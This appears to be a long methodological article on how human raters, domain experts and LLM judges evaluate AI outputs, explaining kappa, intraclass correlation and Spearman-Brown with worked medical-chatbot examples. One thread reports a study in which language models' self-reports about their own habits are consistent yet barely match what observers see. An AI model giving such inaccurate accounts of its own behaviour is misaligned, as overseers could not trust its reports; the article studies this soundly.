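# Human raters and domain experts as judges of AI behaviour, and group consensus as a check on AI self-reports

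## Raters, ratings and self-reports, and how agreement is measured

Human evaluation of AI means asking people to judge what an AI system produces. These people may be online crowd workers, chatbot users, or professionals such as nurses, physicians and psychiatrists, and they mostly judge text, such as an answer to a patient's question. Developers and researchers rely on these judgments to decide whether a system is fit for some use, or which of two systems is better, because most open-ended tasks have no answer key. People disagree, so an evaluation normally asks several of them and combines their verdicts. The value of the result then depends on how far they agreed, which can be measured in several quite different ways.

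A rater is a person who judges AI outputs by scoring them, labelling them or choosing between them. A domain expert is a rater with professional training and practice in the output's field. Experts do not always agree (psychiatrists judging AI outputs have agreed poorly), which is one reason to measure agreement. Researchers often give raters a rubric, meaning written criteria with a description of each score, so that a 2 means roughly the same thing from one physician as from another. The consensus is the single judgment that researchers derive from several raters by averaging, voting, discussion or a statistical model. Some evaluations also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person.

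A chatbot's 400-word answer is a sample of its behaviour, and "too long" is an observer's rating of that answer. A self-report is the system's own statement, made on request, about its behaviour, its quality or its confidence. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected all three for the same 25 language models. To collect self-reports, Contreras had each model answer 300 questionnaire items about its own habits 30 times. Most items were statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five answers to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. Then 151 crowd workers rated a subset of 300 answers for qualities such as wordiness and caution, and three LLM judges rated the full set.

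### Scores, labels and choices

The statistics that suit a rating depend on its form. A score places an output on a numbered scale, such as 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) for accuracy. A label puts the output in a category, such as safe or unsafe. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a 3 means, but the choice doesn't show whether either output was good.

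Ratings of any form should be reliable and valid. Reliability is how far the ratings would be the same with other raters or on another occasion, and validity is how far they measure what the researchers want to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten physicians who all learned from the same superseded guideline will agree about an answer that repeats it. In a 2012 tutorial on agreement statistics for health researchers, McHugh blurs this distinction by treating the percentage of disagreements between two raters as the percentage of wrong data, which is correct only if raters who agree are never both mistaken. She quotes a passage in which Jacob Cohen, the statistician who devised the kappa coefficient, observed that judging tasks typically have no criterion of correctness.

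The same problem is more pronounced in self-reports. In Contreras's data, the models' questionnaire scores were highly consistent between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965, but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models was 0.09. The questionnaire was therefore reliable but mostly not a valid measure of what observers saw.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is percent agreement: the number of outputs to which both gave the same label, divided by the number of outputs. Its weakness is that raters will agree some of the time by luck, and if nearly every output gets the same label they will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

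κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance.

Suppose two nurses each label the same 100 chatbot answers. Both label 90 of them "safe" and 2 "unsafe". They disagree on the other 8, and each nurse calls 4 of those "safe". Percent agreement is 92%. Each nurse used "safe" 94 times and "unsafe" 6 times. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and on "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so chance agreement is 88.72%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

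If the same nurses rate a different batch and both say "safe" on 46 items, both say "unsafe" on 46, and again disagree on 8, percent agreement is still 92%. Each nurse now uses each label half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

| | Few unsafe answers | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Split | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
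| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Approximate 95% interval for kappa | −0.18 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

The low value reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. In the first batch each nurse flagged six answers as unsafe, and only two of the flags coincided, so the 92% figure makes their agreement look better than it is for the purpose of catching unsafe answers. But 0.29 doesn't show that the nurses are poor judges, because the batch contained too few unsafe answers to test them well. The interval in the last row, which uses the usual large-sample standard error, runs from worse than chance to fairly good agreement. Recalculating from the same 100 labels wouldn't settle the question, but a batch with more unsafe answers would.

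Skewed labels can produce a low kappa despite high agreement in real data too. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of the coefficient for several raters, was 0.027. On other items all eight gave the same answer for every record, and the researchers could not estimate kappa because the labels did not vary. McHugh cites a milder case, a comparison of people with machines at spotting spoiled laboratory samples, which found 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555.

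McHugh's more basic objection is that kappa's chance term assumes the raters guessed on every item, independently of each other, at rates that match their overall use of the labels. Trained nurses don't rate this way, so kappa may subtract too much. She advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa. With two raters and two labels, it is better still to report the four counts, because readers can use them to calculate either figure and to see how often the raters agreed on the rare label.

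The same formula can be used for pairwise choices, but kappa depends on how the choices are recorded. If the researchers randomise which output appears on the left and record each choice as "left" or "right", chance agreement is near one half and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so 70% agreement gives about 0.40. If they record the choice by system instead, and nearly everybody prefers the same system, chance agreement rises and kappa falls, as it did with the nurses' first batch.

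Cohen's kappa is for two raters. For three or more, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha suits designs, common in crowd work, in which many people each judge only some of the outputs. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for categories, ordered scales and numbers.

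### Agreement on scores

On a four-point scale, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 1 and 4. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that when the weights grow as the square of the gap, weighted kappa is equivalent to the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the measure most studies use for scores.

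The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the outputs. Write S for the variance between outputs, R for the variance that arises because some raters are more generous than others, and E for the remainder: one rater's particular dislike of one particular answer, plus noise. In the notation of variances that ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out, the coefficient for a single rater is

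ICC(1) = S / (S + R + E)

and the coefficient for the mean of k raters is

ICC(k) = S / (S + (R + E) / k)

Averaging leaves the differences between the outputs as they were and shrinks everything that comes from the raters. The two coefficients are tied together by a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Wong and Paritosh measured the reliability of averaged ratings on WordSim-353, a widely used set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had each scored for similarity of meaning. One person's scores had a reliability of 0.590, and the mean of all 13 had a reliability of 0.950. To check the second number directly, they collected two new sets of ratings, each from 13 people, and compared the averages. Agreement between the averages was 0.940, against 0.574 for single ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, given only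 two ratings per word pair, closely predicted how reliability rose from one rater to thirteen.

They complained that language researchers kept reporting the single-rater figure for data that everyone used only as averages. Medical studies of chatbots can err in the other direction. In *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1 on 17 questions that parents ask about congenital muscular torticollis, a condition in which a tight neck muscle tilts an infant's head to one side. Ten experts, most of them in rehabilitation medicine, read the 2018 physical therapy guideline on the condition. Working alone, they then scored each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, readability, safety and overall quality, using a rubric that described the score levels. The reported ICC for accuracy, 0.875, applies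 to the mean of the ten experts' scores.

Inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single expert's reliability as 0.875 / (10 − 9 × 0.875), or about 0.41. The same calculation works for the other three scales and for the ends of the confidence intervals.

| Scale | Mean of ten experts, as reported (95% interval) | One expert, as implied (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 (0.763–0.947) | 0.41 (0.24–0.64) |
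| Safety | 0.827 (0.671–0.927) | 0.32 (0.17–0.56) |
| Overall quality | 0.847 (0.710–0.936) | 0.36 (0.20–0.59) |
| Readability | 0.676 (0.385–0.863) | 0.17 (0.06–0.39) |

Both columns are correct, but they have different uses. The 0.875 is the relevant figure for a team that wants to know which of the 17 answers most need rewriting and will go by the average of these ten experts. The 0.41 is the relevant figure for a clinic that plans to have one physiotherapist check each answer before a parent sees it. It should concern the clinic, because it means that more than half of the variation in one expert's accuracy scores comes from the expert or from noise rather than from the answer. According to the formula, raising the reliability of the average to 0.9 would take 13 such experts for accuracy and more than 40 for readability.

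Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure and the figure for the mean, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the averaged data. The need for both is clearest with very large panels, where the coefficient for the mean can be close to 1 even if the raters share only a weak common signal. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 players rated the accuracy of six items in a gamified task, and the ICC was 0.31 for one player and 0.99 for the average.

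### Which ICC, and for whom

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC and warn that they can give different results on the same data. Besides choosing between one rater and a mean of several, a researcher has to decide whether differences in raters' generosity count as error. An absolute-agreement ICC counts them and keeps R in the formula. A consistency ICC drops R, so two experts score as perfectly consistent even if one always gives a point more than the other.

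Kim and colleagues used the consistency form. This is defensible for ranking the 17 answers, since all ten experts rated all of them and a generous expert raises every answer's score equally. It is less defensible when the score itself matters, for instance if a hospital released only answers scoring 3 or better. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters. Such differences probably existed here. A rough calculation from the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, which Kim and colleagues print for every question, gives a single-expert ICC for accuracy of about 0.32, rather than 0.41, when differences in generosity count as error.

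The torticollis study's result applies only to its ten experts, because the study used a mixed-effects model, which treats them as the only raters of interest. Koo and Li write that such a result cannot be extended to other raters, even ones with similar qualifications. Hardly any reader of such a study is interested only in those particular experts, and ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed in this way. Their view seems right for AI evaluation, where someone else will almost always judge the next output.

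A low ICC can also occur because the outputs are similar in quality. The ICC is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between outputs, so when all the outputs are about equally good, it can be low even if the raters agree closely. In the torticollis study, readability had by far the lowest of the four ICCs, although the experts agreed slightly more closely on readability than on accuracy. The typical standard deviation among the ten scores for one answer works out at about 0.62 for readability and 0.68 for accuracy. The ICC for readability was low because ChatGPT wrote clearly nearly every time. Across the 17 questions, average readability ranged only from 3.1 to 3.9, while average accuracy ranged from 2.0 to 3.8.

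The ICC can also be high when raters rarely give exactly the same grade. Banke, Fickert and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, had eight surgeons grade 15 ChatGPT answers about keyhole hip surgery on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 4 (unsatisfactory). To their credit, they used the absolute-agreement form and reported the ICC both for one surgeon (0.58) and for the mean of eight (0.92). All eight surgeons gave the same grade to only one of the 15 answers, the one about how to position the patient, which they graded unsatisfactory. The 0.92 is good evidence that the averages separate better answers from worse ones, but it is not evidence that any two surgeons would give the same grade. The review *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*,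 which covers the reading of fetal heart traces, distinguishes agreement, which is how close the scores are, from reliability, which is the proportion of variation that comes from real differences between the things scored.

### The customary cut-offs

Published studies usually describe these coefficients with adjectives. The best-known scheme for kappa is from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". McHugh, who attributes these bands to Cohen, finds them far too lenient for health care and would place little confidence in any study with a kappa below 0.60. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read images of broken shoulders, uses the bands but acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Under these bands, the two nurses' agreement,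 which was 92% in both batches, is "fair" in one batch and "almost perfect" in the other.

Authors label ICC values differently. Koo and Li state that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, but suggest treating values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* follows an older scheme in which 0.40 to 0.75 is fair or good and everything from 0.75 upwards is excellent. Kim and colleagues call their 0.875 "excellent", which fits the older scheme, but it is good by Koo and Li's bands. Koo and Li would also base the label on the confidence interval, which makes accuracy "good to excellent" and readability anything from poor to good. The implied 0.41 for a single expert is poor by Koo and Li's bands and fair or good by the older scheme.

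The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75 have no mathematical basis. How much agreement is enough depends on the decision and on how much harm a mistake would do. A coefficient of 0.41 might be enough for a first sift of answers that several people will read again, but it would be a poor basis for letting one person clear medical advice for release. The number of outputs also matters. Koo and Li advise at least 30 varied objects and three raters for a reliability study. The torticollis study had 17 answers and the hip study had 15, which helps to explain the wide intervals in the table above.

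### Single outputs and whole systems

Researchers often want to compare systems rather than individual answers, so they average the ratings over many answers from each system. The reliability of these averages is a separate quantity from the reliability of ratings of individual answers. Raters who disagree about individual answers may still produce averages that rank the systems consistently, because their disagreements partly cancel out. Raters may also agree well about which answers are good because some prompts are harder than others, yet still not produce a dependable ranking of systems that are very similar.

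Contreras measured agreement on both single answers and whole models. For single answers, the ICC among human raters ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the quality rated. For whole models, Contreras split each model's ratings at random into two halves, checked how well the two sets of averages matched across the 25 models, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for the halving. The results ranged from 0.31 for deference and wordiness to 0.62 for caution. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from a median of 37 ratings per model, but those ratings were spread over different answers to different prompts, and the models may not differ much in some respects.

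A hospital deciding whether one particular answer is safe to send therefore has to use the figure for single outputs, however well the ratings separate one system from another. The figure for whole systems matters when comparing self-reports with observers, because a questionnaire describes a model's general habits. It also means that even a perfectly accurate self-report could not have correlated with these human ratings at more than about 0.55 to 0.78. Statisticians have a standard correction for this limit.

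## How nurses and other professionals judge AI outputs

Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot's medical answers are good enough usually ask a small group of clinicians. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 such studies published up to July 2025. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single speciality. Twenty-two studies used one or two raters, and only 21 used six or more. All but one of the studies tested some version of ChatGPT. The most common rating tools were five-point scales (24 studies) and rubrics the researchers wrote themselves (23).

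Nearly all of these evaluations follow the same steps. The researchers choose questions, collect answers, recruit raters, write a rubric and let the raters practise with it. They then hide where the answers came from, if they can, have each rater score alone, and settle the differences. A mistake at any step can distort the result before the researchers calculate a kappa to measure agreement between raters.

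### Choosing questions and collecting answers

Researchers can write the questions themselves or collect them from people who need answers. For *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness and Safety of ChatGPT-4o Responses on Pressure Injuries* (Soddu, De Vito and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers, both specialists in pressure injuries (skin damage from prolonged pressure, for instance under a breathing tube), wrote 60 questions about infants based on guidelines and other literature. This covered the subject systematically, but a question built from a guideline is probably easier for a language model than one from a nurse who doesn't know which guideline applies.

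In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) tested three GPT-3.5 chatbots on questions from callers to the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre's phone line. Nurses on the line summarised 200 callers' questions and the answers they had given, and the researchers put the same questions to each chatbot. Two of the chatbots, Alice and Azure, could draw on the clinic's website and the Australian treatment guidelines, and the third was ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers used five questions for practice and dropped three more because the nurses had answered them wrongly, so a chatbot could equal the nurses but never beat them.

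The remaining 192 questions included 78 about the clinic itself, such as its opening hours, and the rest were about general sexual health. The physicians who judged the answers rated 39.3% of ChatGPT's answers correct on the clinic questions and 82.2% on the general ones. Azure got about 69% of each right. Azure did better overall, by 69.3% to 64.8%, but which of them is better for a clinic depends on how many of its callers ask about the clinic itself.

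Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions on a much larger scale. They asked 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda to record questions about typical patients, and received 7,143 in three weeks. Six local nurses rejected 1,534 of these because the recording was inaudible, the question lacked information a clinician would need, or the worker hadn't followed the set format. This is a sensible way to build a clean dataset, but health workers will ask incomplete questions in practice too, and the best reply is often to ask for the missing information. The workers had also attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case fully. The workshop and the nurses' filtering gave the AI systems better questions than they would get in use.

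Researchers should take as much care with the answers as with the questions. Soddu and colleagues entered each question into ChatGPT-4o once, in a new session, on 4 January 2025, so their data can't show how much its answers to the same question vary. If a study compares AI with people, their answers should also have the same form. The Melbourne nurses wrote notes with a median length of 25 words, while the chatbots' medians ranged from 83 to 137 words.

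In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 common questions about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexually transmitted infections. All 36 answered first unaided and then with the help of ChatGPT-3.5. The aided answers scored higher, but because they were also second attempts, the design can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of practice.

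The Lagos workers used ChatGPT-3.5 in March 2024, and the results appeared in 2026. Such delays are normal, so these studies are better evidence about how expert panels work than about what current chatbots can do.

### Recruiting the raters

Soddu and colleagues looked for certified experts in neonatal pressure injuries through their professional contacts. They approached nine, in five countries, and five took part: three Italians, one Spaniard and one Portuguese, with a median of ten years' experience. The four who did not take part might have scored differently. Experts recruited this way may also share the researchers' training and opinions, which would raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

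The three physicians who judged the Melbourne answers are all co-authors of the paper. They had between 7 and 25 years of experience in sexual health medicine and knew the clinic's patients well, which must have helped with questions about the clinic. But they were also judging two chatbots that their own team had built.

In Rwanda, the raters were six general practitioners with three to five years of experience. The general practitioners who wrote the human answers had two to five years, so the raters were hardly more experienced than the doctors they judged. The organisers wanted a panel that would represent clinical judgment in frontline care, and these raters do, but they would be a less obvious choice for catching errors that only a specialist would notice.

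### Writing and practising the rubric

Five of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed did not define their criteria. Others used the same word to mean different things, so Yang and colleagues classified "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on each study's definition. Only 12 of the 71 rated whether an answer could cause harm.

The wording of the score levels matters just as much. Soddu and colleagues report that over 90% of ChatGPT-4o's answers about infants' skin injuries received relatively high ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety. This is true only if a 3 out of 5 counts as high. For accuracy, 20 of the 60 answers got a 3, which the rubric defined as a balance between correct and incorrect items. Another 38 got a 4, two got a 2, and none got a 5, so the panel rated no answer completely correct. For safety, 21 answers got a 3, which meant that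 the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that the answer was safe.

Their completeness scale had a different fault. A 5 required information beyond what the experts expected, but the prompt had told ChatGPT to be concise, and no answer got a 5.

Judging by a single criterion can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the Melbourne study, Azure had the highest safety score, at 97.9%. The researchers had restricted Azure to the material they supplied, and it couldn't answer 24 of the 192 questions. Saying that it has no answer is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it doesn't help a caller much. When Latt and colleagues excluded those 24 questions, Azure's overall correctness rose from 69.3% to 79.2%, close to Alice's 83.9%.

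Raters need practice because even a clear rubric leaves boundaries to interpret. Yang and colleagues cite five studies that reported such problems, including raters who read the same criterion differently, couldn't tell neighbouring scores apart, or had too little training. The Melbourne physicians rated five practice questions and then met to discuss where their scores differed. The Lagos raters attended an online orientation, and Soddu and colleagues held a training session. These steps should make ratings more reliable, but they can't correct a bad rubric. A panel trained on the 3 in Soddu and colleagues' accuracy scale would only apply it more consistently.

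### Blinding

Blinding matters because knowing the source can shift a rater's scores. Soddu and colleagues' experts knew that every answer came from ChatGPT. The Melbourne physicians didn't know which chatbot was which, but they always saw the nurse's answer first, labelled "Nurses". Latt and colleagues reasonably explained that the nurses' notes would have been recognisable anyway. Still, the study is blinded only for comparing the three chatbots with each other, not for comparing them with nurses. The nurses' 98.5% correctness score came from three physicians who knew they were marking the clinic's own nurses.

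Hiding the source of each answer is often not enough to blind raters. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, two thoracic surgeons rated answers from several chatbots without seeing the chatbots' names, but the researchers acknowledge that each chatbot's formatting gave it away to some extent. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* tested its blinding by asking clinicians to guess whether a person or a language model had written each message to a therapy patient. They guessed right more often than chance, and were considerably better at recognising messages written by people than those written by the model. More studies should ask for such guesses, because they take very little effort to collect and show how far the blinding failed.

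The Lagos study hid the source of the answers and shuffled them, but the aided answers averaged about 120 words, compared with about 75 for the unaided ones. A rater who noticed this could have guessed the source of many answers correctly.

### Scoring alone and settling differences

The four Lagos raters were a paediatrician, a family doctor, an obstetrician-gynaecologist and a nurse. They had five days to score the 1,080 answers on six criteria and write justifications. If each rater read every answer, they averaged 216 a day, which left little time to think about each answer.

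Their agreement varied a lot between criteria.

| Criterion | Fleiss' kappa, aided answers | Fleiss' kappa, unaided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Contextualization (fit with Nigerian circumstances) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Empathy | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Raters agreed least on safety, where a mistake would do the most damage. Most answers scored 4 or 5 for safety, and this skew may partly explain the low agreement, although accuracy scores had the same medians and quartiles and raters agreed clearly more on them. Raters could also mark safety "not applicable", but not accuracy, which gave them one more way to differ on safety. Whatever the cause, this panel's average safety score deserves less confidence than its average completeness score.

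Raters can approve of most AI answers without agreeing on which ones are better. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians approved of between 65% and 79% of the answers, depending on the criterion, but the ICCs ran from −0.18 to 0.05, which indicates almost no agreement between raters. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians comparing summaries of hospital stays gave the same rating in only 26% to 47% of cases, but came within one point of each other in 63% to 88%. A study will therefore report much higher agreement if it counts one-point differences as agreement.

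Researchers then have to combine several scores into one. Soddu and colleagues took the majority score if all five experts agreed, or if four agreed and the fifth was one point away. Otherwise a co-author, one of the two people who had written the questions, scored the answer again and guided the decision on a final score. A sixth expert who had no part in the study would have been a better choice, although the co-author may well have been the best-informed person available.

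In Rwanda, two doctors scored each answer independently and then met, with a third doctor supervising, to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers removed 18 of the 524 questions because the doctors couldn't settle their differences, but these may be the questions on which a health worker most needs good advice. The researchers also didn't record how scores changed during the discussions, so nobody can tell how far the doctors agreed beforehand or whether one of them usually gave way.

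Discussion can also make a sample look bigger than it is. After the Melbourne physicians met to discuss their differences, Latt and colleagues counted each physician's verdict on each answer as a separate case, turning 192 questions into 576 cases. Three verdicts on the same answer aren't independent, especially after a meeting. With 192 cases, the 95% interval around Alice's 85.2% would run from about 80% to 90%, rather than the published 82% to 88%. Alice still scores well above the other two chatbots, but the data aren't enough to rank Azure and ChatGPT.

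### Nurses as raters

Nurses appear in all sorts of roles in these studies, but they seldom do the rating.

| Study | Raters | What they rated | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soddu and colleagues | Five certified experts in neonatal pressure injuries | 60 answers | ChatGPT-4o, January 2025 |
| Latt and colleagues | Three sexual health physicians | 195 answers by nurses, 585 by chatbots | Three chatbots using GPT-3.5, 2024 |
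| Munnee and colleagues | Three physicians and one nurse | 1,080 answers by health workers, half with AI help | ChatGPT-3.5, March 2024 |
| Rutunda and colleagues | Six general practitioners | Six answers to each of 524 questions | GPT-4o, Gemini-2-Flash, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, 2025 |

The Melbourne nurses supplied answers for physicians to mark. In Rwanda, nurses screened the questions and wrote some of the answers, but only doctors scored them. Soddu and colleagues used five experts who all had a master's degree in wound care, and the paper describes them as wound care experts, not as nurses.

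Some studies use nurses as judges. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, two oncology nurses with more than five years' experience scored answers about patient cases for correctness, clarity and conciseness, without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers rightly calculated agreement from the nurses' first, independent ratings. But with only two raters, one unusually strict nurse would shift every average.

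Nurses' time also limits these studies. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, clinical nurse specialists compared answers from plain GPT-4o with answers from a version that first looked up relevant documents. Each nurse rated eight pairs, because a pilot had shown that they could manage no more in an hour. The researchers also had an LLM judge rate the pairs, which they built from GPT-4o with the same kind of document lookup. Unlike the nurses, this judge was therefore also one of the two systems being compared.

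Very few study designs allow a direct comparison between nurses and physicians. *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control* is one that does. Eight infection-control nurses and eight doctors each rated the same 165 sets of outputs from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including usefulness and actionability. Half of each group was senior and half junior, so the effect of profession can be separated from that of seniority. However, the main outcome was the mean over all the raters. If the nurses thought a recommendation wouldn't work on a ward but the doctors liked it, the mean would hide the disagreement. Studies like this should also report the two professions' ratings separately.

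*Beyond accuracy* concerns nursing but doesn't depend on nurses' judgment. It compared 240 care plans for women who had recently given birth, half by ChatGPT 5.5 and half by DeepSeek V3, and is one of the few studies to test a recent model. Its expert raters gave all 120 ChatGPT 5.5 plans the top score for safety (mean 5.00, standard deviation zero). The plans may have been excellent, but when every plan gets full marks, the scores can't show which was the least safe or whether the raters would have caught a dangerous one. Including a few plans with deliberate errors would have tested whether the raters could catch them.

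*Evaluation of large language models for nursing support in maternal venous thromboembolism* tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, on questions about blood clots in pregnancy and after birth. The criteria came from a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of a survey until their views converge. Agreement was very high (kappa = 0.892), which the researchers take as a sign that their framework is robust, though agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity.

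### What experts and lay people look for

Experts and lay people would write different rubrics, so they differ before they give any scores. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and people who had sought such experts' help, to write criteria for judging AI outputs. They also had five language models write criteria for the same tasks. All three groups wrote criteria twice, first after seeing only the prompt and again after seeing an output.

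The experts considered what the reader would learn in the long run, and wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions. The lay users cared more about whether the answer was well presented and easy to use. The language models mostly wrote procedural checks on whether the output had followed the instructions. After seeing an output, the experts added criteria in response to its errors and the lay users in response to what it left out, while the language models did neither.

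The criteria from all three sources also became more alike once the output was visible, because everyone started writing about features it contained. This is a good reason to ask experts to write the rubric before they see any answers. Otherwise, a dietitian who has read a fluent meal plan may forget to ask about a drug interaction it doesn't mention.

Yang and colleagues found studies whose raters were poorly suited to what they were asked to judge. In some, clinicians judged whether patients would find an answer comprehensible or empathetic, a question patients can answer more directly. Panels combined clinicians with other people in 9 of the 45 studies about public health information and in none of the 26 about clinical practice.

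In the Lagos study, a separate lay panel of eight women of reproductive age compared 128 pairs of answers, each consisting of an aided and an unaided answer by the same health worker to the same question. They trusted the aided answer more in 60.0% of comparisons, found it more caring in 57.6%, and found it easier to understand in the same percentage. The clinicians gave the aided answers significantly higher scores on every criterion for all three kinds of health worker, but the lay panel saw a clear improvement only in the answers by community health extension workers, where they found the aided version more caring 75.0% of the time. With nurses' answers, the lay panel's choices were close to even.

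The lay result may partly reflect the order of the answers. Munnee and colleagues describe the unaided answer as option A and the aided one as option B. If every pair used that order, a slight tendency to pick the second option would have looked like a preference for ChatGPT.

The two kinds of rater can also agree. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* had patients and five physicians judge how several chatbots and Google Search answered patients' questions. Both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. Yet the physicians hardly agreed about individual answers, with an ICC of 0.109 for one physician's ratings and 0.379 for the mean of all five. As in Contreras's study, the ratings distinguished between systems better than between individual answers.

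### Doctors and LLM judges in Rwanda

Expert panels are too expensive for routine use. The Rwandan doctors received $9.17 for each answer they rated. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that fee, having doctors check answers would cost over $13 million a year if each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day.

The same research group therefore tested whether language models could do the checking. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five LLM judges the doctors' 11-criterion rubric and four examples of human scores, then had them rate about 3,000 answers the doctors had already rated. They called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

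| LLM judge | Compared with the doctors overall | Criteria on which it was equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | Close, but not close enough to count as equivalent | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma-20B | More lenient | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | Much harsher | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Much more lenient | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS-70B | More lenient | 0 of 11 |

Combining the judges into a "jury" helped only a little. The best jury was equivalent on five criteria, but this probably overstates its performance, because Williams and colleagues chose each judge's weight to fit the same human scores they then used to test the jury. With all five judges weighted equally, the jury was equivalent on one criterion.

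The LLM judges were much more consistent than the doctors. Pairs of LLM judges had a mean weighted kappa of 0.53, against 0.32 for pairs of doctors, and an LLM judge that rated the same answers twice gave nearly the same scores, with a kappa of 0.90. But the mean kappa between an LLM judge and a doctor was only 0.22, so the LLM judges shared a standard that differed from the doctors'. The doctors' kappa of 0.32 was low even though they had already discussed their scores and moved to within one point of each other. A narrow spread of scores may explain this, as it did for readability in the torticollis study.

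The LLM judges and the doctors differed most on demographic bias. The LLM judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, while the doctors saw problems in some. Williams and colleagues conclude that language models can't recognise biased content. That may be right, and local doctors are well placed to notice when advice doesn't suit a rural Rwandan woman, but the rubric's wording may also have contributed to the gap. The heading was "Potential for Demographic Bias", but the question under it was how far the answer avoided bias, so a rater who went by the heading could have reversed the scale.

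Each standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of a higher score only slightly when the doctors or GPT-5 judged the answers, but more than doubled them when Claude did and more than tripled them when Gemini did. Williams and colleagues also report that the doctors favoured answers by fellow clinicians, which may mean that the doctors were more favourable to human answers than the LLM judges were. It can't mean that they gave those answers the higher scores, because in Rutunda and colleagues' analysis of the same ratings, Gemini-2's answers beat the general practitioners' by 0.83 points on average, largely because the raters found that the practitioners' short answers left things out.

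### Where LLM judges come closer to experts

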